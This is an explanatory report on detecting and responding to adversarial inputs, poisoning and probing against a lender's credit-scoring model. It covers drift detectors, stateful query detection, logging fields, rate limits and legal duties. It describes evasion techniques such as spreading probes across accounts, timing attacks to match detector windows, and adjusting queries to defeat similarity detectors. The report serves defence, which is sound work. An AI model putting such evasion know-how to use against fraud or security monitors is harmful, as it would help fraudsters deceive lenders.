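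Suppose a lender's prediction model reads income and its detection model reads the debt-to-income ratio. Both reject an applicant who truthfully reports an income of 2,250 and has a ratio of 0.50. If the applicant instead claims 100,000 and the lender keeps the stored ratio, the prediction model approves but the detection model still rejects, and this disagreement reveals the false claim. If the lender recomputes the ratio as 0.01, both models approve and the method detects nothing. The method works only when an attacker can change the features of one model without improving those of the other.

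The system tracks how often the two models disagree:

PD_t = λ · PD_{t−1} + (1 − λ) · d_t

Here d_t is 1 if the models disagree on record t and 0 if they agree. With λ = 499/500, each new record has a weight of 0.2 per cent. The system signals possible drift when PD_t differs from its normal value by more than three standard deviations. Experts then label a batch of records, and the system retrains both models if accuracy has fallen significantly.

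The researchers tested this on simulated attacks. Each stream contained 20,000 records, half of them malicious. The attacker began probing after 1,000 records and attacking after 10,000. The attacker also left out any attack records that looked uncertain. One of the methods compared, margin monitoring, tracks increases in uncertain predictions.

| Data | Accuracy with no update | Margin monitoring | Predict-Detect | Every record labelled |
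|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements (people or bots) | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Margin monitoring missed all four attacks because the attacker avoided records whose classification was uncertain. The version of Predict-Detect that divides the features again after each attack found all four, and needed labels for only 2.5 per cent of the records. In longer streams with five attacks, it raised five alarms on each dataset. A version that kept the original division raised between five and seven, but revealed less to a returning attacker.

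The method is better at detecting large campaigns than small ones. If the models normally disagree on 5 per cent of records, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the alarm sounds above 8 per cent. In the earlier example of 50 crafted applications among 100,000, disagreement would rise only to about 5.05 per cent, even if the models disagreed on all 50. Crafted records would have to make up about 3 per cent of the total to trigger the alarm.

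The experiments also kept the honest records unchanged, so they did not test whether the method can tell an attack from a fault. A broken feed that supplies only the detection model's features would also increase disagreement and might look like an attack. Experts could recognise the fault when they label the batch, but a lender may wait months to learn who repays.

Disagreement between models can at least help a lender decide which records to check first. In a synthetic stream where 10 per cent of records were malicious, experts labelled a tenth of the batch after an alarm. Of the records they labelled, 10 per cent were malicious when the researchers chose them at random, and 43 per cent when the researchers took up to half from cases where the models disagreed. The retrained model's F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.86. A lender that selects records this way should not use them to estimate how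 common attacks are, because the sample deliberately over-represents malicious records.

### Genuine drift and poisoned streams

An operator that retrains on recent data has to follow genuine drift while resisting poisoning. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) separates three cases: noise, which is random mistakes; genuine drift, which reflects a change in the world; and adversarial drift, which is false data designed to damage the model without being noticed.

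An attacker can inject individual false records or a cluster that looks like a new customer group. The cluster is harder to recognise because its records are consistent with each other. It may cause an unnecessary model update or delay a necessary one, and it can use up the budget for expert labels. Korycki and Krawczyk expect genuine drift to become more prominent over time, whereas attacks may be periodic and usually make up a small share of the data. These differences are a weak guide for a lender, since seasonal changes are also periodic, new customer groups often start small, and a patient attacker can increase the volume gradually.

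One drift detector trains a small neural network to reconstruct recent records. It signals drift when the network's errors on new batches stop following the earlier trend. To limit the effect of false data, the detector also reduces the influence of extreme records on training and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

The researchers compared their detector with five standard ones on 12 data streams. With their detector, the model's accuracy did not fall sharply on any stream, even when 25 per cent of the records had false labels. With the others, accuracy often approached random guessing as the share of false labels rose. Their summary measure of robustness is harder to interpret. They define it as a relative loss of performance, so lower should be better, but their tables treat the highest values as best.

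The results suggest that the detector can ignore false data while it follows genuine drift, but not that it can identify an attacker. Although the paper distinguishes noise from malice, the researchers simulated attacks with individual records by giving random wrong labels to randomly chosen records, which is also how one would simulate noise. An operator needs a separate alert for the ignored records, since they may be the only trace of a campaign.

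### Changes that common drift detectors miss

Many drift detectors compare two time windows, such as this week and last week. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that this comparison cannot detect some changes, however good the statistical test and however much data there is. For example, two adjacent windows of equal length cannot reveal a pattern that repeats once per window.

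Suppose a group sends 70 crafted applications every Monday, and a detector compares consecutive seven-day windows. Once the campaign is under way, every window includes one Monday and therefore 70 crafted applications, so the detector finds no difference. It could detect the campaign only when it starts or stops. Comparing each week with a fixed reference period can help, unless that period already contains the same average number of crafted applications per week.

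Simulations agreed with the theory in all but one case. In streams of 1,000 records with a repeating change, comparing two adjacent windows of 100 records did not detect drift. The smallest p-value in each stream was usually between 0.27 and 0.39, far above any normal alarm threshold. Using a reference window that grew over time detected the same change every time or almost every time. Hinder and colleagues add that such hidden patterns may be numerically unstable, so an attacker with imperfect timing might still be noticed.

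The same blind spot can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for a leak in a water network using pressure data that also varied with demand. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly flagged the leak when it used one-week windows, because the weekly cycle cancelled out. A lender can suppress weekly variation in the same way, but this will also hide an attack that repeats weekly. Running several detectors with different window lengths helps, since together they miss only the patterns that all of them miss, but the shorter windows bring back the weekend alarms.

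Detectors that test one feature at a time miss changes in the correlations between features. They would miss a data feed that attaches applicants to the wrong bureau records, and also a campaign that alters the relations between fields while keeping each field's distribution the same. Monitoring each integrity constraint's failure rate over time would expose both, if a constraint covers the broken relation.

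### Signs of probing

Probing means sending a series of inputs to learn how the score responds. Most of these inputs fail, so probing can leave more evidence than the input that finally succeeds. Stateful detectors, which keep a history of earlier inputs, look for this evidence.

#### The original experiments

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested the idea on small colour images. Their system stores each account's recent queries in a compressed form that places similar images close together. It calculates each new query's average distance to the 50 most similar stored queries, and flags the new query if that distance is too small. They set the limit so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary training images, sent in random order, would cause a false alarm.

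Two attacks were tested that see only the model's decisions. One needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, while the other needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both always succeeded eventually. The defence makes them more expensive, because the operator closes an account after each alarm and the attacker has to open another. If an account cost 5 to open, replacing 288 of them would cost 1,440, which would deter only smaller frauds.

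The researchers also tried to evade their own detector by rotating, brightening or otherwise altering each image, so that successive queries looked less alike but still revealed what the attacker wanted to know. When they combined this with the first attack, each attempt still triggered at least a hundred alarms on average. The detector cannot catch a transfer attack that needs only one submission, because there is no series of queries to examine.

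#### What later tests found

*Blacklight* (2020) reports that the original detector flags only a small share of an attack's queries, partly because it clears its history after each alarm. An attacker with many accounts can therefore continue. Blacklight instead computes short fingerprints from parts of each image and compares them with a database that covers all accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences of this kind have cut the success rate of leading attacks, in some cases to zero.

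*AdvQDet* (2024) reports that a 2023 attack by Feng and colleagues bypassed the existing detectors by adjusting its step sizes until successive queries no longer looked similar. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that harmless queries can also be unexpectedly similar, so comparing queries one pair at a time produces false alarms.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) look for groups of similar queries, then test whether the model's scores within each group follow a pattern over time. Legitimate queries can also be similar, such as successive stills from a security camera, but their scores should vary without a trend. An attacker uses each score to choose the next query, so the scores tend to move in one direction.

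| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries found | CIFAR-10: harmless queries flagged | ImageNet: attack queries found | ImageNet: harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard image collections. The figures are averages over five attacks. The harmless queries deliberately included thousands of camera stills, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms.

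Lee and colleagues also found a weakness in fingerprints that depend on rounding. A lender that rounds income to the nearest 100 before comparing records would store 2,249 as 2,200 and 2,251 as 2,300. An attacker who can guess the rounding can make near-copies look different. Their system adds a secret random shift before rounding, so the attacker does not know where the boundaries lie.

#### Applying the idea to tables

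All of these experiments used images, and tabular data needs a different measure of similarity. In the earlier ten-attempt search for the lowest income that gets a loan, the applicant halves the remaining range each time, so the first two attempts are 51,125 and 26,688. These incomes are 16 standard deviations apart, so the two records would look unrelated by ordinary distance, even if the applicant typed the same values in every other field.

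OWASP lists Gower distance among the distance measures for tabular data. It scales the difference in each field from 0 to 1, then averages over all fields. If two records have 28 fields and differ only in income and ratio, their distance is at most 2/28, or about 0.07, provided the software caps each difference at 1. Without the cap, one extreme value could make the distance large even though the other 26 fields match.

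Such a search would also end before the image detectors could react at their current settings, since the original one needs at least 50 earlier queries and the 2026 system examines groups of 15 or more. A lender can use a simpler check, because every version of the application leads to the same person's bureau record. Three different incomes for one person within an hour are reason to investigate, regardless of the distance between the records.

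#### Steadily improving scores

OWASP describes a typical search as a series of small changes during which the model's confidence generally rises. Lee and colleagues test for such patterns with the Ljung–Box statistic:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of scores, and rₖ measures how strongly each score correlates with the one k steps earlier. Suppose the predicted default probability falls in equal steps from 0.77 to 0.28 over 15 versions of an application. The correlation between neighbouring scores, r₁, is then 0.8. With only that term, Q is 11.7 and the p-value is about 0.0006, well below the researchers' chosen alarm limit of 0.025.

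The test detects dependence over time, which can have harmless causes. A customer who pays off a debt and checks their eligibility every month will also produce steadily improving scores. That customer's bureau record changes along with the score, whereas a prober usually changes only what they type.

#### Sudden concentration in one leaf

In tree models, another sign is a surge of records into a leaf that normally receives few. In Hall's O'Reilly article, a colleague gives the hypothetical example of a leaf that held 0.1 per cent of the training data but receives 75 per cent of the records in one hour. If 1,000 records arrived in that hour, the leaf would receive 750 instead of the expected one.

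Such a concentration could occur if many people share a false record that works, but it could also come from a fault. The partner whose software multiplies every ratio by 100 would send all its customers to the leaf for the highest ratios. The operator therefore has to examine the records in the leaf and apply the same checks as for a burst of rule failures.

Smaller concentrations of records are hard to interpret because an ensemble has so many leaves: 500 trees with 30 leaves each have 15,000. An operator that tests every leaf each hour and accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm per leaf should expect about 15 false alarms an hour. Attackers can also avoid the check by imitating common records, which end in leaves that already receive many records.

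Hall also proposes a feature that counts how many similar records the system has recently received. A person could review records with a count above zero, and a later version of the model could learn to penalize high counts. Penalizing them is risky for a lender, because honest people reapply after correcting a mistake, and someone could harm another applicant by submitting near-copies of their application.

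### Attackers who use many accounts

The account with 40 failures in 400 requests was easy to find because the attacker sent every request from it. If the attacker spreads the requests over 100 accounts, each account sends four and usually has no more than one failure. About 0.8 per cent of ordinary accounts with four requests also have at least one failure, so no single account stands out.

The total number of failures is not much more informative. On a day with 100,000 requests, the lender normally expects 200 failures, with a standard deviation of about 14. The attack raises the number to about 239. Chance alone would produce a daily total that high once or twice a year, and a minor fault at one partner could easily have the same effect.

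The lender can recover the signal by grouping requests by something the attacker has to reuse, such as a device, a telephone number or the bank account that receives the money. If all 100 accounts name the same bank account, the group again has 40 failures in 400 requests. But innocent applicants can also share details, for example when a broker submits applications for hundreds of clients from one computer or when students share a university network.

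Some attackers place unrelated requests between their probes. OWASP therefore recommends comparing all inputs within a time window, not just consecutive ones. This takes more computation and produces more accidental matches. A window of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs, so if one unrelated pair in 10,000 looks similar, the comparison produces about 50 false matches.

### Legitimate users who resemble probers

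OWASP warns that systematic testing and research can look like an attack. In lending, a customer may try ten loan amounts to see which one the lender will approve, and a comparison website may do the same for thousands of customers. Each customer's applications are nearly identical, their scores often improve, and they stop once one is approved.

Which field changes between attempts is often more informative than how many there are. Applicants can choose the amount, the term and sometimes the purpose of a loan, so changing these is normal when shopping for a loan. But a person has only one date of birth and, at any given time, one true income. Someone might correct a typing error once, or switch from income before tax to income after tax, but ten different incomes in an hour are hard to explain innocently. Automatic retries after a timeout are easier to recognise because the copies are identical.

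The lender's own testers may produce the most suspicious records, since their job is to systematically enter impossible values and contradictory fields. The lender can register the testers' accounts and exclude them from the alarms, but anyone who takes over one of those accounts could then probe the model unnoticed. Sending test traffic to a separate copy of the system removes the need to exempt any accounts.

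## What to log and how to respond

Investigators can group records by sender, or compare them with a software release, only if the system stored the sender, the original values and the software versions. Several organisations publish advice on what to store and how to treat a suspicious record. Some of this advice is based on experiments, but the advice on logging is based mostly on professional judgement.

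### The basis of current guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy cites studies in which researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and circumvented 13 published defences, and it concludes that developers should test any new defence with attacks designed to defeat it. It names three kinds of defence that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which takes the most common prediction over many copies of an input with random noise added) and formal verification (a mathematical proof that no change within a set limit alters the prediction). Each reduces accuracy, adds computing time or does both. Smoothing and verification guarantee the prediction only for changes up to a certain size, so they offer little protection against an applicant who types 100,000 instead of 2,250.

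A discussion draft from NIST (2026) adapts general security controls to predictive models. It proposes event logging, input validation and fail-safe procedures, but so far only names them. One of its two examples is a model that screens job applicants' CVs, where, as in lending, the person who wants a good score writes the input. NIST planned a full draft by June 2026, but on 20 October the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline.

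OWASP gives the most detailed advice on logging and supports it with general security standards rather than tests. MITRE ATLAS links each countermeasure to the attack techniques it should hinder, usually in a sentence or two and without measured effects. PromptRiskDB's *Monitoring and Maintenance*, which appears to reproduce another ATLAS entry, recommends logging inputs and outputs, which it says can also deter attackers who want to go unnoticed. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) describes measures Microsoft used to protect its own products. Hall calls his article for O'Reilly a brainstorm and says he is not a security expert.

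| Advice | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test defences with attacks designed to beat them | NIST | Experiments, mostly on images |
| Train on adversarial records | NIST, OWASP | Experiments, including the tabular ones described earlier |
| Limit the number of queries | OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, Marshall and colleagues | Query counts from attack experiments, but no cited trial of a limit on a live service |
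| Give coarser scores | OWASP, MITRE ATLAS | Mostly judgement |
| Log inputs, outputs and versions | OWASP | Judgement and general standards |
| Fall back on a simpler model | O'Reilly | Judgement |

Logging needs less experimental support than the other measures. Nobody can rerun a record on the right model without knowing which version scored it.

### The log record

Each field in the log should answer a question that an investigator is likely to ask.

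| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time and request number | In what order did the events happen? |
| Raw value, before cleaning | What did the sender submit? |
| Value after cleaning | What did the model read? |
| Imputation or clipping applied | How did the software change the value? |
| Failed rule | Which check did the record fail, and by how much? |
| Model and schema version | Which software should the investigator use to rerun the record? |
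| Score | What did the model return, before any rule or person intervened? |
| Fallback used | Did a default or a backup model replace the score? |
| Final decision | Did the record obtain anything? |
| Pseudonymous source | Which other records came from the same account or device? |
| Later outcome | Was the information true, and did the borrower repay? |

The parser and the validation rules need version numbers too, because a change in either can cause a burst of failures. OWASP also recommends logging each deployment or rollback of a model and each change to a detector.

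An operator that logs only cleaned values loses the evidence it needs most, the raw inputs. Suppose the lender uses the Python expression discussed earlier to clip monthly income at 9,000, which is four standard deviations above the mean.

| Raw text | Likely explanation | Logged value if the lender stores only cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| "9,000" | A genuine income | 9,000 |
| "27,000" | An annual income of 27,000 in the monthly field | 9,000 |
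| "100,000" | A false claim or a typing error | 9,000 |
| "1e999" | An attempt to produce infinity | 9,000 |
| "nan" | A missing-value code or an attack on the software | 9,000 |

If the software also recomputes the debt-to-income ratio from the cleaned income, it gets 1,125/9,000, or 0.125. The record is then consistent, and nothing in the log shows that anything was wrong.

The system should store the raw value as text, because JSON, a common log format, can't represent NaN or infinity as numbers, and some software writes null instead. Because the sender controls the text, the logging code also has to limit its length and escape or remove line breaks, which an attacker could use to insert false log entries.

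The system should log the raw input values before it calls the model and add the rest of the log entry afterwards. Otherwise, if a request crashes the model, the operator will have no record of the input that caused the crash.

Here is the entry for the altered loan application:

```
request        A-20871
time           14 Sep 2026, 10:42:07 UTC
source         account k7f3, device k19c
raw            income "100,000"; stored ratio "0.50"; payments "1125"
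cleaned        income 9,000; ratio 0.50
changes        income clipped from 100,000 to 9,000; nothing imputed
failed rules   income above 20,000; ratio should be 0.01, not 0.50
versions       parser 3.1; schema 11; rules 7; model 4.2
score          0.08 (refuse at 0.30 or more)
fallback       none
decision       held for review
outcome        (empty until known)
```

The model alone would have approved this application. The lender held it because the rules checked the raw income before clipping.

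### From a failed rule to a decision

The entry reaches an analyst because it failed two rules. The analyst groups entries by source and finds one earlier application, which the same account sent at 10:31 for the same person. That application listed an income of 2,250 and scored 0.77, so the lender refused it. The account sent the flagged application eleven minutes later and changed only the income.

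The release log shows that the lender installed parser 3.1 at 08:30 that morning. A parser that drops decimal points would turn "1,000.00" into 100,000 without any attack, but the raw text is "100,000", so the parser did not add the zeros. Of the 3,000 applications since the release, six failed the ratio rule, which is the usual 0.2 per cent. A fault in the web form could still have changed the text before the server logged it, so the analyst also submits a known test record through the form, and it arrives unchanged.

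Next, the analyst replays the application on a separate copy of the system, with the bureau data from the log.

| Replay | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw text with the logged versions | 0.08 |
| Raw text with the previous parser | 0.08 |
| Income of 2,250 with the logged versions | 0.77 |

The first result matches the log. A mismatch could have meant that someone had altered the live scoring code. The second result rules out the new parser as the cause, and the third confirms that the income alone turned a refusal into an approval.

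The evidence now favours a deliberate change, but an applicant who typed their savings into the income field after a refusal would produce the same log entries. The analyst asks for a payslip and an explanation. The payslip shows 2,250 and the applicant offers no explanation, so the lender records an attempted evasion and the reasons for that conclusion. If the applicant had never replied, "unresolved" would have been more accurate. Labelling every case as either "fault" or "attack" would add errors to the data that the lender later uses to set its alarm limits.

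In many companies, no single team would see all of this. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) observes that fraud analysts and security staff each see part of an attack and struggle to connect the signals. In the lending case, the fraud team might have the payslip while the security team has the request history. If both teams use the same source codes in their logs, they can match the payslip to the request history.

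Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger so many false alerts that staff cannot find the real ones, and suggest limiting the alerts from any one source. The limit should apply only to alerts, since the analyst will still need every log entry. Grouping failures by account also leaves staff with less to review, because 400 failures from one account become one case.

### Responses and their costs

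OWASP recommends choosing a response according to the certainty of the detection, the type of threat and the possible damage. In the earlier example of 100,000 applications, a detector flagged 45 crafted applications and about 1,000 honest ones. The costs below are based on that example where possible.

| Response | Effect on an attacker | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Stops the record at once | About 1,000 people lose the loan or have to start again |
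| Quarantine | Keeps the record out of decisions, averages and training data | About 1,000 people wait |
| Human review | Brings in evidence from outside the record | The same wait, plus requests for documents |
| Rate limit | Slows a search for a successful record | People who correct mistakes or compare offers have to wait |
| Coarser scores | Hides small improvements | Applicants cannot see how close they came |
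| Conservative fallback | Avoids one model's weakness | People with unusual but true records may get a worse decision |

As with the fixed rules described earlier, rejection is suitable only for impossible values, and quarantine is safer for contradictions. Quarantine only postpones the decision, so the lender needs a deadline and someone to review the queued applications. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 1,045 applications would take about 261 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes, and attackers try to deceive the checks. NIST reports that ID.me, an identity-verification company, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020.

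#### Rate limits

OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours under a limit of one query a minute. According to NIST, recent attacks by outsiders typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take under 17 hours at that rate. A lender can set a much stricter limit, such as three applications a day per person. 1,000 queries would then take 11 months, but the ten-attempt search for the lowest successful income would still take only four days, and a transfer attack may need just one submission.

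An attacker with many accounts can avoid a per-account limit, so OWASP also suggests an overall cap, although an attacker could use up that cap and block honest customers. OWASP accepts that some services cannot limit requests, including fraud detection with strict time limits. A card issuer, for example, cannot make a customer wait a minute between two purchases.

#### Coarser scores

Suppose the lender shows applicants their predicted default probability. With the stored ratio, raising the stated income from 2,250 to 2,350 lowers the probability from 0.77 to 0.76, so the applicant can see that the change helped. If the lender rounds to the nearest tenth, the displayed value stays at 0.8 until income has risen by about 190. If the lender shows only the decision, the applicant sees no change until income reaches about 6,100.

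Hiding confidence makes it much harder to search by following small improvements, but the ten-attempt search needs only the model's decisions and works as before. OWASP compares hiding confidence to gradient masking, an older defence that proved fragile by itself, and recommends that operators measure the benefit instead of assuming it.

#### A conservative fallback

Hall proposes that when the main model and a simpler, trusted model disagree widely, the operator either uses the trusted model's prediction or sends the record to a person, and logs the incident either way. In the earlier comparison of the logistic and three-tree models, using the trees' prediction would stop the loan for the false income of 100,000 but also refuse the genuine applicant who earns 15,000.

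The fallback has to be at least as strict as the main model for records an attacker can produce. If it is more lenient for some of those records, anyone who can trigger the fallback can choose the easier model. Hall adds that the operator must protect the trusted model from changes.

### What error messages reveal

The wording of a message can help an attacker as much as a score can.

| Message | What an attacker learns |
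|---|---|
| "Income must be a number." | Almost nothing |
| "Incomes above 20,000 need a manual check." | To claim 19,999 |
| "Your income does not match the ratio on file." | That a stored ratio exists, and that a new application might replace it |
| "Please send a payslip." | That something caused a check, but not what |

Vague messages make mistakes harder for honest applicants to fix, since they may not realise that they typed an extra zero. The lender can instead show every applicant the values they entered and ask for confirmation before scoring. This helps people correct mistakes without revealing any rules, because it shows only what they typed.

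Delays can also reveal a rule. If most applicants get an answer in seconds, a flagged applicant who waits until the next day can infer that they failed a check. The lender can make this inference less reliable by also requesting payslips from a random sample of ordinary applicants. A 1 per cent sample would inconvenience about 1,000 more people in the example, but the lender could also use it to estimate how many stated incomes are false.

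The law limits how vague a final refusal can be. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that turns down a consumer to give the specific main reasons, either automatically or on request. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. A lender can therefore keep quiet about which check caused a delay, but it cannot withhold the main reasons for a refusal in order to protect its model.

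### Privacy and retention

A log of raw applications contains people's incomes, debts and device details, often including people who never received a loan. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data its purpose requires and keep them only as long as that purpose lasts. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the data remain personal data for a lender that can match the codes to people.

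If the codes come from a simple hash, which turns a telephone number into a fixed string of characters, anyone who obtains them can reverse them by trying every number. Nine unknown digits allow only a billion possibilities, which a modern graphics card can test within seconds. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the lender stores the secret key separately from the codes. Changing the key protects privacy further but breaks the link between old and new records, so a lender that changes it every month cannot group the records of a slow campaign across months.

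Investigators would like to keep logs until they know who repaid, which may take years. A reasonable compromise is to keep all entries for a fixed initial period, then only unresolved cases, confirmed attacks and a random sample of ordinary records. The lender needs the sample to estimate how often a rule flags honest people, which it can't do from suspicious records alone. It can delete the source codes once it knows the outcomes.

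The log also needs protection, because it pairs inputs with scores and lists the rules each record failed, which is what an attacker would need to train a copy of the model. Skylight's attack on Cylance began with scores in the product's logs.

### Legal duties

Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, an AI system intended to assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores is high-risk, unless it is used to detect financial fraud. The lending model in the examples would therefore be high-risk, but a model that only scores card payments for fraud would not be under this provision. The distinction is less clear for a system that does both, such as one that checks for false incomes and feeds the result into the credit score.

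Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists required fields only for certain biometric systems, so a lender has to decide what to log. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

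Under Article 15, high-risk systems need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they also need measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make the model err. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and names no test, so it doesn't specify which of the measures above would be enough.

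These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to record incidents that affect their information systems and to identify the causes. A malformed request that crashes the scoring service would probably count as one, but a false income that only produces a wrong score may not. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. That is long enough to check many early defaults against what the borrowers originally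 typed, provided the lender kept the raw values.
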